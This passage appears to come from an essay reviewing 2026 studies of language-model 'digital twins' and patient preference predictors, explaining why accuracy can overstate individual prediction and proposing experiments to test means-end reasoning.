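Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, ran this test on 480 people from 12 countries. A language model, in the role of a sociologist who specialises in the subject, summarised each part of a person's survey answers, producing one summary for demographics and 13 for values. A language model then read the summaries and answered the questionnaire as that person. Given all 14 summaries, it reproduced 90.8% of the answers. Because the summaries were written from those same answers, this figure measures how much the summaries preserve, not how well unknown values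 can be predicted.

Without one subject's summary, accuracy fell to 57.4%. A plain list of statements, which is how Jiang and colleagues describe a person, gave 52.1%. Both figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model than GPT-4o. The summaries helped most with religion, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.0%, and helped much more in Britain (from 54.1% to 67.8%) than in Egypt (from 58.2% to 58.3%). When Wang, Ren and colleagues also removed the demographic summary, average accuracy fell to 54.8%, so the model was relying partly on assumptions about what people of that country, age and class tend to believe.

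The improvement over the plain list suggests that the way a person is described to a language model matters. It is less clear whether either method captures much that is specific to an individual, because the main comparisons are with other ways of describing the person, not with guessing the most common answer. Wang, Ren and colleagues found higher accuracy on topics where people's answers varied less (a correlation of −0.58 between accuracy and a measure of variety), and guessing the most common answer for everyone would produce the same pattern. The World Values Survey scores from Jiang and colleagues can't supply the missing comparison either, because they come from different people and a different way of counting correct answers.

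### Newer models and similar wording

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tested three newer models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small, on two surveys of attitudes to vehicles. One survey was about self-driving cars (500 people, 22 questions) and the other was about light electric vehicles such as scooters (426 people, 21 questions). The models saw about 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and predicted the rest.

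Survey questions often resemble each other, and people tend to answer similar questions similarly. Someone who agrees that a self-driving car would be fun will probably agree that it would be enjoyable. To check whether the models' predictions relied on more than this similarity, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared them with a simple rule. The rule writes out each possible answer as a sentence, then uses standard text-comparison software to pick the one closest in meaning to something the person has already said. It uses no information about how other people answered.

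On self-driving cars, all three language models beat the rule at every level of information. On light electric vehicles, only Gemini 3.7 Flash beat it with 80% of the answers known, and none did with 20% (about four answers) known. These comparisons use Cohen's kappa, which is zero when a predictor agrees with people only as often as expected by chance, so a common answer inflates it less easily than it inflates accuracy.

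The difference between the surveys has at least two possible explanations. The answers on self-driving cars are freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training, while the answers to the other survey are private. Self-driving cars are also a much more common research topic, so the models may have learned from similar surveys. Either way, the private survey is the better guide to how well the models would predict a new person's views on an unfamiliar subject. On that survey, when the models had little information about someone, they predicted no better than a rule that compares sentences.

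Training on a population may help more than using a newer model. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, do this in two stages. They first adjust a language model's weights to fit everyone's survey answers, and extract the main directions of that adjustment. For each person they then learn only how strongly to apply and mix those directions, with a small extra correction:

W(person) = W₀ + s U(Σ + C)Vᵀ + αβᵀ

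W₀ stands for the original weights, and s sets the overall size of the adjustment. U, Σ and V describe the shared directions, while C, α and β are specific to each person. With eight shared directions, C contains only 64 numbers for each set of weights. This suits surveys with 20 to 40 answers per person, far too few to train a separate model for each. Much as in Chajewska and Koller's method, the population supplies the structure and the person's own answers show where they fit into it. Li and colleagues report that their method is at least as accurate as an earlier one that learns many more numbers per person.

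### Accurate digital twins that know little about the individual

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given a long record of one person's answers and prompted to respond as that person would. Many twins use a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's creators reported that its twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. An earlier project built twins of 1,052 people from interviews and survey answers. Their accuracy was 86% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, compared with 74% for twins given only demographics.

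Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, retested digital twins of the 2,058 Americans with six language models on 17 tasks. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%. But for a given question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was mostly below 0.30. In about half of the tasks, the correlation was no higher than random answers could produce.

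Both results can hold at once because accuracy rewards knowing what people in general say, while the correlation rewards knowing who differs from whom. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say yes to a question. A twin that says yes for everybody is 70% accurate and knows nothing about anyone in particular. Another set of twins might give these results:

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
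| Twin says yes | 55 | 15 |
| Twin says no | 15 | 15 |

These twins are also right about 70 people, and their answers have a correlation of 0.29 with the real ones. The correlation shows that their answers contain some information about individuals, which can't be seen from their accuracy.

Zhang and Ma calculated a second correlation, across many questions for one person, which was medium to large. This need not reflect knowledge of the person. Nearly everyone cares more about their family than about politics, so a twin that gives the average answer to every question will reproduce that difference for almost anybody. The twins also guessed too high when people's answers were low and too low when they were high. Some of this error is unavoidable when information is limited, just as the best guess about how much Tomás valued security was closer to the average than his score on tradition.

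Wang, Hunt and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in 12 experiments from the same dataset. In each, two groups of people answered slightly different versions of a question. The researchers compared how far people's and twins' answers shifted between versions, and tested whether the twins' answers predicted which people in each group would answer unusually high or low. In an experiment on framing, which presents the same choice as a gain or a loss, the shift was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between their answers within groups was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

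Many of these tasks were puzzles about probability or judgement, and a person's values and background may reveal little about how they solve those. Wang, Hunt and colleagues therefore tried a more favourable case, where party membership obviously matters. Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222 within parties. By the formula used for Tomás, this reduces uncertainty about a person's answer by less than 3%. A model given someone's party can predict much of how the parties differ, but it needs more information to predict how one Republican differs from another.

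Some of the twins were also more sensible than people. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk a disease than risk harm from something they did, but only 0.2% of the twins from two models refused it. In a test of anchoring, an irrelevant number usually distorts people's estimates of how many countries Africa has, but almost all of the twins from some models gave the correct answer, 54. An observer who assumed that people choose efficient means to their ends would also expect them to be more sensible than they are.

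The choice of information made a large difference when Zhang and Ma had digital twins fill in a personality questionnaire. Twins given only demographics did badly, while those given a selection of answers closely related to personality did almost as well as those given everything.

### Predicting what patients would want

Relatives already make predictions like these in hospitals. Suppose Miriam's father has severe pneumonia and can't communicate, and his doctors need to know whether he would want a ventilator. Under a common legal and ethical standard, Miriam should choose what he would have chosen.

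*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 studies of how well people predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the surrogate or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

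This score also needs a baseline, such as a rule the same three researchers proposed in 2007 that uses no information about the individual. It assumes that people want a life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of restoring their ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't want it. When the researchers tried the rule on existing data, it was about as accurate as relatives. Knowing someone for decades therefore seems to do little to help relatives predict these wishes, perhaps because they rely on their own. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that relatives' predictions were closer to what the relatives would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted.

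In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a more refined statistical tool, the patient preference predictor. It would use a survey of many people to find which characteristics go with which treatment wishes, then predict what an incapacitated patient would most likely choose. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, so that its predictions would reflect the patient and not just similar people.

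Earp and colleagues argued that such a predictor was feasible but did not build one. The digital-twin studies suggest that a test of one could mislead, because a model might write just like Miriam's father and predict 70% of his answers correctly while predicting almost nothing about how he differs from other men his age. A fair test would compare the predictor with relatives like Miriam and with the 1% rule on the same patients. The patients would also need to answer the questions twice, because a predictor can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Even then, the patients would only be imagining the illness, and some might judge it differently once they had it.

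An accurate guess about what someone would choose is not consent. If Miriam's father refuses a ventilator, his refusal has authority because he is entitled to decide. A prediction that he would refuse lacks that authority, just as a correct prediction that he would sell his house doesn't transfer the house to the buyer.

Defenders of predictors can reply that nobody can get his consent now. Miriam is guessing too, and if the aim is to treat him as he would have wanted, it seems perverse to prefer the worse guess. He could also have agreed in advance to doctors using a predictor, which would be real consent to the procedure, though not to the particular treatment. But he may have wanted Miriam to decide even if she predicts his choice inaccurately. Respecting his wishes would then mean letting her decide, and the predictor could at most inform her.

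The reply works only because he can't answer. Someone who can still speak for themselves is entitled to be asked, even if a predictor would be right 99% of the time. An AI that doesn't ask because it is confident of the answer is making a decision that belongs to the person.

Other critics object to the kind of evidence used. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that a patient preference predictor relies on bare statistics about a group, which many people consider an improper basis for judging an individual in court. If the doctors withhold the ventilator because 80% of men like him would refuse it, they have not considered any of his own reasons. A prediction based on his goals and beliefs would consider them. Miriam might know, for example, that he cares most about living at home and thinks a ventilator would leave him in a nursing home. She could then ask the doctors whether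 he was right about the nursing home, but the 80% figure is not based on any belief of his that she could check.

### Testing for means-end reasoning

None of these scores shows that a predictor reasoned from ends to means. On the coarse World Values Survey questions, a vote of similar respondents scored within about one point of the best trained model. The vote relies only on correlations and does not represent what anyone believes or what leads to what, so a language model with a similar score may be using correlations, means-end reasoning or both. The hidden answers also concerned familiar subjects, on which thousands of other people's answers were already available. These tests therefore favour statistical methods and leave out the new outcomes for which de Font-Reaulx thinks derivation is necessary.

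One way to separate the two methods is to change what a person believes while keeping their ends the same. Researchers could write short profiles of patients who differ in how much they mind the flu and in what they think the vaccine does, then ask a language model how much each patient wants it. If the patients have no other reasons for or against the vaccine, the means-end formula gives these values:

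| The patient believes the vaccine | Flu is worth −100 to them | Flu is worth −20 to them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers their risk by 8 points | +8 | +1.6 |
| Makes no difference | 0 | 0 |
| Raises their risk by 3 points | −3 | −0.6 |

The patient who minds the flu more wants the vaccine more in the top row but less in the bottom row. A predictor that had learned only that people who fear the flu tend to want the vaccine would predict, in every row, that the left-hand patient wants it more.

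This reversal matters more than whether the answers go down from row to row, because statistical associations could also explain a decline. Zhang and Ma warn that when researchers give a language model one fact about a person, it may fill in others that usually go with it. Describing someone as 65 years old may also suggest that they are retired. The model may likewise infer that a patient who thinks the vaccine causes the flu distrusts doctors, and predict a refusal for that reason. But if the distrust lowers both answers in the bottom row by a similar amount, it can't change which is higher.

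The model's training data might also include accounts of people who avoid the vaccine because they fear the flu. Researchers could guard against this by inventing a product, such as a spray that changes the risk of an imaginary plant disease, and checking whether the same reversal appears. They could also vary the numbers. If someone thinks the spray is twice as effective, its value as a means should double. Researchers could run the same test on systems that pair a language model with an explicit Bayesian calculation, then check which estimate was wrong if the prediction failed.

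Passing would show that a model's predictions change as means-end reasoning requires, but not that real people's values change that way, because the patients are fictional and the correct answers come from the formula.

A second experiment could test that with real people. Researchers would first ask participants how much they care about various outcomes. They would then describe an unfamiliar product and give each participant one of two true facts about it at random, perhaps one about a benefit and one about a risk. Participants would then say what they expect from the product and how much they want it. The researchers would need to ask about expectations because the nanotechnology study suggests that people with different values can draw opposite conclusions from the same text.

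Several predictors would then estimate how much each participant wants the product. The first would give everyone the average answer among those who read the same fact. The second, a population model trained on how people's values correlate, would use each participant's known values but not their new beliefs. The third would add those beliefs as further items to correlate. The fourth would put the same values and beliefs into the means-end formula, and the language model would also get both. If the formula beat the third predictor, the advantage would have to come from how it combines values and beliefs, because both predictors had the same information.

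The formula could also turn out to be the less accurate predictor. Coppock and Green found that changing one political attitude often leaves related ones unchanged, and people may be just as slow to revise what they want when they learn what it leads to. If so, a language model that reasoned perfectly from ends to means would predict what these participants had reason to want rather than what they actually wanted.
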